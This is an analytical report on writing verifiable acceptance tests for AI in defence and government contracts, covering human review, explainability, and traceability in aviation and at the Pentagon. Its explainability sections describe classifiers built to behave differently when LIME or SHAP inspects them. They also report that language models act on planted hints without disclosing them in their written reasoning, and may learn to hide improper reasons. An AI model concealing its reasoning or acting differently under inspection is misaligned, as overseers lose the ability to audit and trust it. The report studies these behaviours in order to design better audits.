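Buyers can use two existing standards to write such tests into a contract. MIL-STD-1472, the Pentagon's human engineering standard, sets design criteria for controls, displays, labels and alarms, many of them specific enough for an inspector to measure. An inspector can use it to confirm that a warning is legible, but not that an operator will act on it. ANSI/HFES 400, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in 2021, defines nine human readiness levels, modeled on the scale engineers use for technology maturity. Level 6 calls for a human-system design matured through trials in a high-fidelity simulation or the real environment. Level 8 calls for full testing of the finished system with representative users, and level 9 for successful operational use with continued monitoring of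 how people and system perform together. A buyer could require level 8 before fielding and name a planted-error test as part of the evidence. The scale describes only how far testing has gone, so the buyer would have to set the pass mark for operators.

### How many planted errors a threshold needs

In a hypothetical test, a tester plants 20 wrong recommendations among many sound ones, and the operators catch 12, or 60%. The exact 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%, so the result can't distinguish operators who miss nearly two-thirds of errors from operators who miss about a fifth. Operators who flipped a coin for each planted error would catch 12 or more about a quarter of the time.

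To estimate a catch rate p to within a margin w, at 95% confidence, the tester needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

planted errors. For p = 0.6 that is 93 for a margin of ten points and 369 for five.

Good teams must also be able to meet a contract's threshold, as with the claims reader. For example, a contract might require 95% confidence that operators catch at least 80% of planted errors.

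| Planted errors | Catches needed to pass | Chance that a team at 80% passes | Chance that a team at 90% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 4.4% | 23% |
| 22 | 21 | 4.8% | 34% |
| 82 | 72 | 4.6% | 81% |

All three rules protect the buyer about equally well, but the two short tests would fail most teams that comfortably exceed the requirement.

The 82 errors also have to be rare enough that operators don't expect them. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the test needs 1,640 recommendations, which take about 55 hours at two minutes each. Ten operators could share the work, with about eight planted errors each, but the trials would not be independent because a careless operator will miss several errors. If the correlation between one operator's results is a modest 0.1, the required number of errors grows by a factor of about 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7. The test then needs roughly 140 errors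 and 17 operators, which is expensive but feasible for a large program.

Responsibility for a failed test is harder to assign. The supplier builds the interface, but the government selects and trains the operators, so each can blame the other for a low score. The contract could specify the training course and require that test operators be chosen at random from those who complete it. The score would then reflect the interface, training and operators together, and the supplier would know in advance how the operators would be trained and chosen.

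### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the Iran war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts it at more than 170. The public evidence only partly supports the many commentators who have treated the strike as a case of over-reliance on AI.

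US responsibility is well supported, though not officially acknowledged. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post story in which a US official and a person familiar with the targeting said the initial investigation pointed to an American strike and probably an intelligence error. The error probably came from an outdated entry in the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times report that in 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site, which had once been listed as a naval facility. The analyst recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody updated the entry.

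The role of AI is much less certain. Maven helped select targets across the campaign, but no published finding shows that it proposed or ranked the school as a target, or that a reviewer approved the target because the software recommended it. O'Connor notes reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* calls the early speculation about AI wrong. It is also unclear whether commanders used target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026.

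To establish over-reliance, investigators would need to know how long reviewers spent on the target, whether their screens showed the age of the imagery, and how often they rejected other recommendations that day. None of this is public. The case also shows a gap in the planted-error test, because even a careful operator may approve the target if the contrary evidence sits in a database they can't see. Some planted errors should therefore be detectable only by looking beyond the recommendation, for example by asking for a recent image.

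Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI checks could catch stale records, but they also give reviewers a second automated system to rely on.

### Human error as the baseline

Defenders of military AI reply that people make terrible mistakes without it, so it should be judged by whether it increases or reduces them. One example, recalled in Lawfare, is the US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its targets. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes authorizing fire on the wrong position as a Ranger platoon leader in 2009, after snipers, machine gunners and radio intercepts had all indicated that position. Two Rangers were wounded.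 Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still wants a person to make the lethal decision.

Analysts who catch only 60% of an AI's errors may still make fewer errors with it than they would alone. A buyer can test this by giving matched cases to analysts alone, to the AI alone and to analysts using the AI. If analysts using the AI do worse than analysts alone, their checking is not making up for the errors the AI introduces.

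But the baseline has to be measured, and the field evidence so far doesn't favor AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early US use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is nobody checking the results afterward, because the military then can't tell whether its tools help.

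Error rates also leave out volume, as Semafor points out. If AI cut the share of mistaken strikes from 2% to 1% but let a force carry out 1,000 strikes in the time 100 once took, mistaken strikes would rise from two to ten. This would count as an improvement under a contract that sets only a maximum error rate, so the buyer also needs a limit on how many recommendations each reviewer handles and a count of the mistakes that get through.

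## Explainability: the research programme and the tests

Reviewers might catch more of a system's mistakes if they could see why it made each recommendation. That hope underlies much of the demand for explainable AI, including the weapons directive's requirement that technologies be explainable to the relevant staff. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, ran a program from 2017 to 2021 to build explainable systems and measure whether their explanations worked.

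### DARPA's definition and measures

In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA described the intended user as someone who depends on an AI system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue. The agency added in its answers to bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), that this person knows the subject but is not an expert in AI.

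In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha write that the agency defines an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, characterize its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future. Nobody can confirm these abilities by examining the software alone, because they concern what a person comes to understand. Gunning and Aha write that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but that the evaluator has to run experiments with people. DARPA planned four main measures, and each has a weakness that a supplier could exploit.

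| Measure | Evidence | How a system could score well without helping |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Ratings of how clear and useful the explanations are | The explanations are persuasive but false |
| Mental model | Users predict what the system will do and where it is weak | Users foresee its errors but can't correct them |
| Task performance | Users' decisions with and without explanations | The AI is so accurate that copying it raises the score |
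| Appropriate trust | Users rely on the system when they should | The test contains too few errors to show misplaced trust |

Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth supplied the psychology, and the Naval Research Laboratory served as evaluator. The experiments had four conditions: full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and a standard system that could not explain itself. Comparing the first and third isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparison with the fourth shows whether the developers gave up accuracy to make the system explainable, which DARPA thought likely because the most accurate techniques tended to be the hardest to explain. The teams chose their own test problems in the first 18 months, and the evaluator was to set common ones for the remaining 30. A buyer has good reason to require common test problems too, because suppliers who choose their own can pick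 ones their systems will pass.

The program's manager, Turek, summarized the findings in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in July 2021. The studies had 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of whom worked unsupervised, for example on Amazon's crowdwork platform. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for users to need them, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. The summary gives no effect sizes for these findings, and it cites a May 2019 report on the first phase, so at least some of the evidence predates the common test problems.

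In one study, radiologists who saw examples chosen to explain an algorithm's diagnosis of collapsed lungs could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. This is a success on the mental-model measure, but it doesn't show that they made better diagnoses. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* concluded that explanations must be highly tailored to their scenario, and that many AI agents that seemed to perform well were too brittle to explain. If so, a buyer can't assume that explanations that worked for one task will work for another.

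DARPA gave buyers a way to run the experiment but no agreed score at which a system counts as explainable. Most researchers have not run the experiment. In 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed studies of recommendation systems, which often come with explanations. CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Putting Explainable AI to the Test"* reports that researchers used five approaches: case studies, comparisons between systems, parameter tuning, surveys and operational evaluations. They tested whether a system matched their own specification far more often than whether it worked as intended in the real world. CSET cautions that other research areas may differ, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* reports a similar gap for explainable AI in general. Most of the tests available to a contract writer therefore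 measure the explanation itself rather than its effect on the reader.

### Fidelity

Much explanation software is post hoc, meaning that it works on a finished model. To explain why a model refused a loan, the widely used method LIME makes many altered copies of the application and records the model's answer to each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those answers, giving most influence to the copies closest to the original. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimizes

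Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the real model, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is its closeness to the original and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weights in g are the explanation. SHAP, the other common method, works in a similar way but uses game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features.

Fidelity is how closely the explanation, g, matches what the real model, f, computed. One simple measure is the share of cases in which g and f give the same answer. Any inspector can recompute this share, which makes it attractive as a contract criterion, but a high share can hide disagreement in the cases that matter most.

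An illustrative classifier sorts 1,000 cases into two groups and gets 100 of them wrong. An explanation model matches it on 950 cases, so its fidelity is 95%. But 40 of the 50 mismatches are among the 100 cases the classifier got wrong. Fidelity is therefore 99% (890 out of 900) where the classifier was right, but only 60% where it was wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, the explanation model is correct whenever it disagrees with a wrong classification. It is therefore right on 930 cases, compared with the classifier's 900, so an auditor who studied only the explanations would be studying a more accurate system than the one the agency bought.

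A contract could require a minimum fidelity on the classifier's errors, but the test would need many more cases. As in the planted-error test, estimating a rate of about 60% to within five points takes 369 errors, and a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time makes that many in about 3,700 cases.

A supplier can also cheat. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical company selling a biased classifier that customers and regulators will inspect with these methods. The altered copies that LIME and SHAP generate often look unlike real applications, so the researchers trained a detector to tell them apart. Their classifier applied a biased rule to real cases and a harmless rule to anything the detector flagged as an altered copy.

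They tried this on three datasets: 6,172 criminal defendants scored by COMPAS, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased rule used only race in the first two and only gender in the third. Against LIME, the harmless feature replaced race as the most important one for every test case in the first two datasets, and replaced gender for 91% of the loan applicants. Against SHAP, the trick displaced the sensitive feature for 84% of the defendants, 100% of the communities and 85% of the loan applicants. When the harmless rule combined two features, the rates fell to 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities.

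The classifiers built to fool SHAP followed the original biased rule on only 75% to 91% of real cases, depending on the dataset, so hiding the bias also reduced it. A classifier built to fool LIME failed to fool SHAP. An inspector can therefore make deception harder by choosing the explanation method after delivery and keeping the choice secret. LIME's simple model could fit its own altered copies very well, because the classifier does use the harmless feature on those copies. Only a comparison on real cases would show that the classifier behaves differently there.

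Researchers are still working on this weakness, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defense against the attack. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that a more basic difficulty is the lack of ground truth for explanations. An agency can test a claims reader on forms whose contents it already knows, but it usually has no list of the true reasons for a complex model's outputs to check explanations against.

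### Stability

A second test asks whether similar cases receive similar explanations. Slack and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani and others in which tiny changes to an input changed the explanation but not the prediction. An applicant who got a different reason for refusal after correcting a typing error would rightly distrust the system. But a method can pass this test perfectly while ignoring the model altogether, so stability alone does not show that its explanations are accurate.

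*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular methods produce saliency maps that depend little on what a network has learned. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. The researchers replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change. Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, produced different maps and passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps with learned and random weights. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model.

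In a second check, the researchers trained new networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

The result for another method, Integrated Gradients, depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they scrambled several blocks of the network, so a person comparing the pictures might conclude that little had changed. But the correlation between the signed values in the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began. If a contract required inspectors to confirm that the maps "change substantially", an inspector who looked at the pictures and one who calculated the correlation would reach opposite verdicts.

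The choice of images also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on images built to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version. A contract would therefore have to specify the images as well as the statistic. Even then, a pass would show only that the explanation depends on the model, not that the explanation is correct.

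### Agreement between methods

Without a known correct explanation to check against, an inspector might run several explanation methods and trust whatever they agree on, as many practitioners already do. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a past bankruptcy count toward refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

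The researchers then measured the disagreement across six methods, four datasets and eight models. Their simplest measure, feature agreement, takes the k most important features from each of two explanations and calculates the share they have in common:

feature agreement = (number of shared top-k features) / k

Stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same direction of effect, or both.

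Agreement varied widely with the type of data. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 when a shared word counted only if both methods gave it the same rank. On photographs divided into large patches, LIME and SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95. On individual pixels in the same kind of photograph, the rankings from two other methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001. A contract threshold of 0.8, for example, would be trivial to meet in one setting and out of reach in another.

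Even a fairly high score can arise by chance. For COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Two methods that each picked five features at random would share 3.6 of them on average, a score of 0.71, and could not score below 0.6. Any threshold has to be well above the score expected by chance.

Some methods also agree because they use nearly the same calculation. SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the input. On COMPAS, these two methods consistently agreed while disagreeing with other gradient methods, so their agreement is not independent evidence. A supplier can also train a model to produce agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a training setting that controls how much explanation methods disagree. This may help a developer who wants consistent output, but once a contract rewards agreement, a high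 score may reflect only that setting.

Disagreement between explanations is still a useful warning if someone knows how to respond to it. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favorite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

### Improvement in users' decisions

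The test closest to DARPA's original purpose compares people's decisions with and without explanations. It needs an answer key for the decisions but not for the explanations. The result depends heavily on what the explanations are compared with.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than the people using it. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its answers, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to copy the AI would have raised their scores, whether or not it helped them understand its answers.

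The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw only the recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the AI's reasons for its top choice 88%, a difference well within chance. None of the explanations in the study, including some that a person had written, significantly improved on showing only the recommendation and confidence.

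The averages combined two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more likely to accept the AI's advice, which made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This is the automation bias that human review is supposed to prevent, and it conflicts with DARPA's finding that explanations help more when the AI errs. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the conflict. On book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's mistakes unaided, one type of explanation raised accuracy on those mistakes by 5%. Explanations may help people reject errors they can already recognize but mislead them about other errors.

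Later evidence supports the finding that the average benefit is small. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, but by only 0.09 over AI advice alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). With an effect of 0.09, the average person who sees explanations does better than about 54% of those who see only the advice. The effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05, which was not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. No type of explanation did reliably better than the others.

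These figures make an acceptance test hard to design. A buyer would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.09 standard deviations, although fewer would do if each person worked both with and without explanations. Detecting a benefit of 0.52 over no help at all would take only about 58 people per group. A supplier would therefore much prefer that comparison, but it would mostly measure the value of the AI's advice.

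User ratings are easier to collect but can be misleading. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching academic papers to suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw passages highlighted by popular explanation methods believed the highlights were helpful, yet they made significantly worse decisions.

A buyer could instead run the planted-error test twice, with and without explanations, showing operators the AI's confidence both times. Explanations would justify their cost if they led operators to reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones.

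### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law imposes a much narrower duty to explain. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down a consumer's completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Citing internal policy or saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

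The duty is still in force and applies whatever technology the lender uses. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, proposed to cut back other parts of it, including the rules on unintentional discrimination, but not the notice requirement.

Much of this is checkable. An inspector can confirm the date of the notice and whether it lists reasons, and lenders must generally keep the records for 25 months. It is harder to check whether the reasons are true. They must describe factors the lender actually considered, even if the applicant can't see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan. This is a limited fidelity requirement, because the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

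The commentary describes how to pick the reasons when a scoring system awards points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The following scores are illustrative.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
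|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 (shortfall 5) | 55 (shortfall 25) |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 28 (shortfall 18) | 30 (shortfall 20) |
| Recent late payments | 12 | 22 (shortfall 10) | 26 (shortfall 14) |

Inspectors using the first comparison would agree that the main reasons were credit history and late payments, while those using the second would agree on income and credit history. The commentary accepts both methods and any other that gives substantially similar results, so the rule becomes a checkable criterion for the content of the reasons only once the lender has committed to one method.

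A complex model has no table of points, so a lender that uses one may estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP, which again raises the problems of fidelity and disagreement. But the law lets inspectors ask whether the factors in the notice were the ones that most lowered the applicant's score, which is a more definite question than whether the model is explainable. They can test the answer by changing those factors and running the model again. An applicant who receives no proper reasons can also sue, which gives lenders a motive to get the notice right.

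### The written reasoning of language models

Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary prose before they answer, and a reader can follow it without knowing about gradients or weights. But this text is also an output of the model, and it may leave out what produced the answer.

Researchers test this by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an addition that points to one option, such as a remark that a professor favors answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and an honest account of the reasoning would mention it. The measure is

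faithfulness = (switches to the hinted answer in which the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

If a model changes its answer after seeing a hint on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 60 of those cases, its faithfulness is 30%. A supplier who counted all 1,000 questions could report that the reasoning concealed a hint 14% of the time instead of 70%, so the contract has to specify the denominator. It also has to require a control in which the tester repeats the questions without a hint, because models sometimes change their answers by chance.

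Published tests of this kind have repeatedly found that models use hints without mentioning them. Models trained to reason at length tend to mention hints more often than older models, but they still leave out many that changed their answers. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out the steps, which leaves less for a reader to check. Developers cannot safely fix this by penalizing bad reasoning during training, because a model may learn to stop writing down its improper reasons while still acting on them.

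Written reasoning remains useful evidence, especially on tasks too hard for the model to solve without it. If a model writes that it plans to skip a required check, an inspector has good grounds to investigate. Reasoning that mentions no problem is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. Hint tests also cover only the influences that a tester thought to plant, so a good score doesn't establish that the model reports other influences.

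A buyer may not be able to run even this test. Some vendors show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, and the summary may leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentioned. An agency that wants to measure faithfulness therefore has to negotiate a contract that gives it access to the full reasoning, at least for testing.

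## Traceability: from software certification to AI records

A system is traceable if someone can follow a result back through records to the data, design decisions, tests and people behind it. An inspector can check these records without knowing why a model gave a particular answer, which avoids most of the difficulties of testing explanations. Aviation offers a long-established model, in which makers of flight software routinely link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that confirm it.

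### How aviation traces software

The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* dates the first edition to 1981 and the current one to 2011. European regulators accept the same guidance under the name ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) lets developers propose another way to show that software is safe, but those who choose DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects.

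A safety assessment sets the software's level based on how badly a software failure could affect the aircraft. Level A covers potentially catastrophic failures, and Level E covers those with no effect on safety. DO-178C has 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. The developer should satisfy every objective for the software's level.

For an illustrative cabin-pressure warning at one of the higher levels, the chain would run as follows:

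1. The system requirement is to warn the crew if cabin pressure falls too low in flight.
2. A high-level software requirement makes this exact: turn on the warning within one second if the cabin altitude exceeds 10,000 feet and the aircraft is in the air.
3. Low-level requirements give the programmer the variables, limits and timing.
4. The source code implements the low-level requirements.
5. Tests check both levels of software requirement, and the developer keeps the results.

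Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that the links between requirements and code run in both directions. Tracing from requirements to code reveals requirements that nobody implemented, and tracing back reveals code that no requirement calls for, which might do something unexpected in flight.

An auditor starts with the developer's plan, which gives the software's level and explains how the team will meet each objective. The auditor then traces some of the requirements to their code and tests, and some of the code back to its requirements. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, the evidence includes test procedures and results, review reports for the requirements, design and code, and an analysis of how much of the code the tests exercised. The auditor also confirms that the tested version is the one going into the aircraft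 and looks at any problems still open. If a developer wants to reuse older software, the FAA also expects a check of its service history, which can reveal problems in flight that the documents don't show.

Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* explains that the level determines how much code the tests must exercise. In the cabin-pressure example, suppose testers use 15,000 feet as a high cabin altitude and 5,000 feet as a low one.

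| Coverage measure | Required at | Tests needed for the warning | An error the tests could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement runs | A, B and C | One: high, in the air | The warning is always on |
| Every decision comes out both ways | A and B | Two: add low, in the air | The code ignores whether the aircraft is in the air |
| Each condition changes the outcome by itself | A | Three: add high, on the ground | The limit is 12,000 feet instead of 10,000 |

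A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests to meet the Level A coverage measure. Meeting it shows only that the tests reached the code, not that they would catch a wrong limit.

### What 95% trace coverage shows

Trace coverage is the share of requirements with a complete link to a passed test. As an illustration, take a system with 120 requirements, of which 114 trace to a passed test:

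trace coverage = 114 / 120 = 95%

Six requirements have no recorded, passed test. Perhaps nobody wrote the tests, the system failed them, or someone forgot to record the links between requirements and tests. The percentage of requirements with a recorded, passed test would be the same whether the six concerned the color of a menu or the function that shuts the system down.

The figure measures the share of requirements traced to a test, not how often the system works. It is also unrelated to the 95% confidence behind the 299 trials of the claims reader. A requirement counts as traced whether its test was one trial or 299. The calculation omits any hazard that nobody wrote a requirement for.

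Suppliers can also raise the coverage figure without changing the software. If they persuade the buyer to delete the six untested requirements, coverage becomes 114 out of 114, or 100%. If they instead split 20 of the tested requirements into four parts each, with a passed test for each part, coverage becomes 174 out of 180, or 96.7%. A contract should therefore fix the list of requirements, require a passed test for each one, and name the official who may approve an exception.

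### Where machine learning breaks the chain

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the behavior into the code. A neural network learns its behavior from examples and stores it as numbers called weights. Each layer of a simple network calculates

y = f(Wx + b)

where x is the input, W and b are learned weights, and f is a fixed function. A few lines of code can do this, and the same lines run whether the network has learned to recognize runways or still has random weights. Every requirement for the network would trace to those few lines, which makes the link useless to an auditor. The weights do determine the behavior, but nobody can point to the ones that satisfy a particular requirement.

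Code coverage also stops being informative for neural networks. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from three aerospace companies, point out that a single test can give 100% coverage because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

The trace therefore has to run through the data, the training and the test results. In guidance published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described the evidence it expects. For a network that must find runways in fog, an auditor could use that evidence to answer these questions:

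| Auditor's question | Evidence from the developer |
|---|---|
| Where did the fog images come from? | A trace from each data set to its source, with reproducible processing steps |
| Did the developer train on any of the test images? | A check that the test set shares no data points with the training and validation sets |
| How did the training go? | Training curves and performance on validation data |
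| Which test covers the fog requirement? | An analysis confirming that test cases cover all requirements |
| Is the model on the aircraft the one that passed? | A description of the final model and a check of each later conversion |

This trace gives an auditor weaker evidence of what caused a failure than the trace for conventional software did. If the cabin-pressure warning fails, an engineer can find the faulty line of code, change it and show that the fault is gone. If the network misses a runway in fog, an engineer might find in the records that only 40 of its training images contained fog. That is a plausible cause, but the engineer would have to retrain the network with more fog images to confirm it, and retraining might change how the network behaves in clear weather.

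Nor can training records establish how well the model will work in service. EASA expects developers to provide a limit on the gap between a model's error in development and its error in operation. One classical limit is

gap < √{[d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N}

where N is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the type of model is, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails to hold. With an illustrative d of 10,000, N of 100,000 and δ of 5%, the limit is 0.55. A model that was wrong on 1% of its training examples could then be wrong up to 56% of the time in service. Getting the limit down to one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

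A separate test set is far more efficient. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, about 18,400 independent test examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, however complex the model. As with the claims reader, the examples have to resemble real use. EASA also warns that changing the data or training afterwards may invalidate the test set, in which case the developer needs a new one.

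### The aviation standards in progress

Aviation bodies have described the problem in detail but are still working on a solution. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021) sets out the gaps in existing standards. The committee is now writing a standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It adds a development process for the model, covering data, training and verification. The existing software and hardware standards still govern how engineers build the trained model into the aircraft.

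The standard's first edition will cover only Levels C and D, and only models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before they enter service. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31. Supporting documents are due in June 2027.

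EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that the proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses in September. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance, which extends to operations with no human user present and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA currently accepts no machine learning in Level A or B components, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, so nobody has yet had to rely on a trace through training data where a failure could destroy an aircraft.

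The FAA has started with individual applications instead of general rules. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins supplied a description of the network and its operating conditions, records of the data and training, and test results. The function was a deliberately easy first case, since it is Level D and the pilot can ignore its advice. The network also replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, so engineers could presumably use the algorithm to calculate the right answer for any test, which most buyers of AI cannot do.

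### "Traceable" at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts. The department's *A Closer Look* defines the third, "traceable", to mean that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", of how developers built it and of how it operates, including through auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The principle is mainly about what people understand, but an inspector can check only the documentation, and "appropriate" is as undefined here as in the weapons directive.

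The fifth principle, "governable", already includes a form of controllability. It calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that show unintended behavior (text reproduced in AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

The department then turned the principles into steps for project teams. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, issued guidelines with worksheets for planning, development and deployment. During planning, a team has to say what task the AI will perform, how to measure success and against what baseline, who owns the data and how they collected it, who is accountable, and how to return to the previous system if something goes wrong. These questions are useful, and an inspector can see whether the team answered them, but the team largely decides what counts as a good enough answer.

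The 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway divided the work across the department into 64 lines of effort. One product was the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) released in November 2023. It builds on the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets, according to ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Introduces Toolkit for AI Ethical Compliance* (2023), and offers assessments that teams can fit to their project. Its main assessment includes a stage called "Log for Traceability". In December 2024 the CDAO added a version for generative AI.

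### What a program manager has to produce

The toolkit is voluntary, so a program manager's binding duties are narrower than its length suggests. For weapons with autonomous functions, Directive 3000.09 requires that the relevant staff be able to audit and explain the technologies and data sources. For other systems, a manager who follows the guidelines would assemble roughly these records:

- the system's intended use and the person accountable for it;
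- the source, ownership, collection and labeling of the data, often in a standard form called a datasheet;
- the model's version, training, performance and known limits, often in a short document called a model card;
- the test plan, the results and the baseline for comparison;
- a log of risks, decisions and changes; and
- a plan for monitoring the system and for rolling it back or switching it off.

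The supplier holds much of this information, so the contract has to require the supplier to provide it. With a commercial language model, the agency may be able to trace no further than the vendor's version number, because vendors seldom reveal their training data in detail. The agency can still record which version it used, what instructions it gave, how the model performed on the agency's own tests and which outputs its staff relied on. These records lose much of their value if the vendor can replace the model without notice, so the contract should either fix the version or require notice and a new test before any change.

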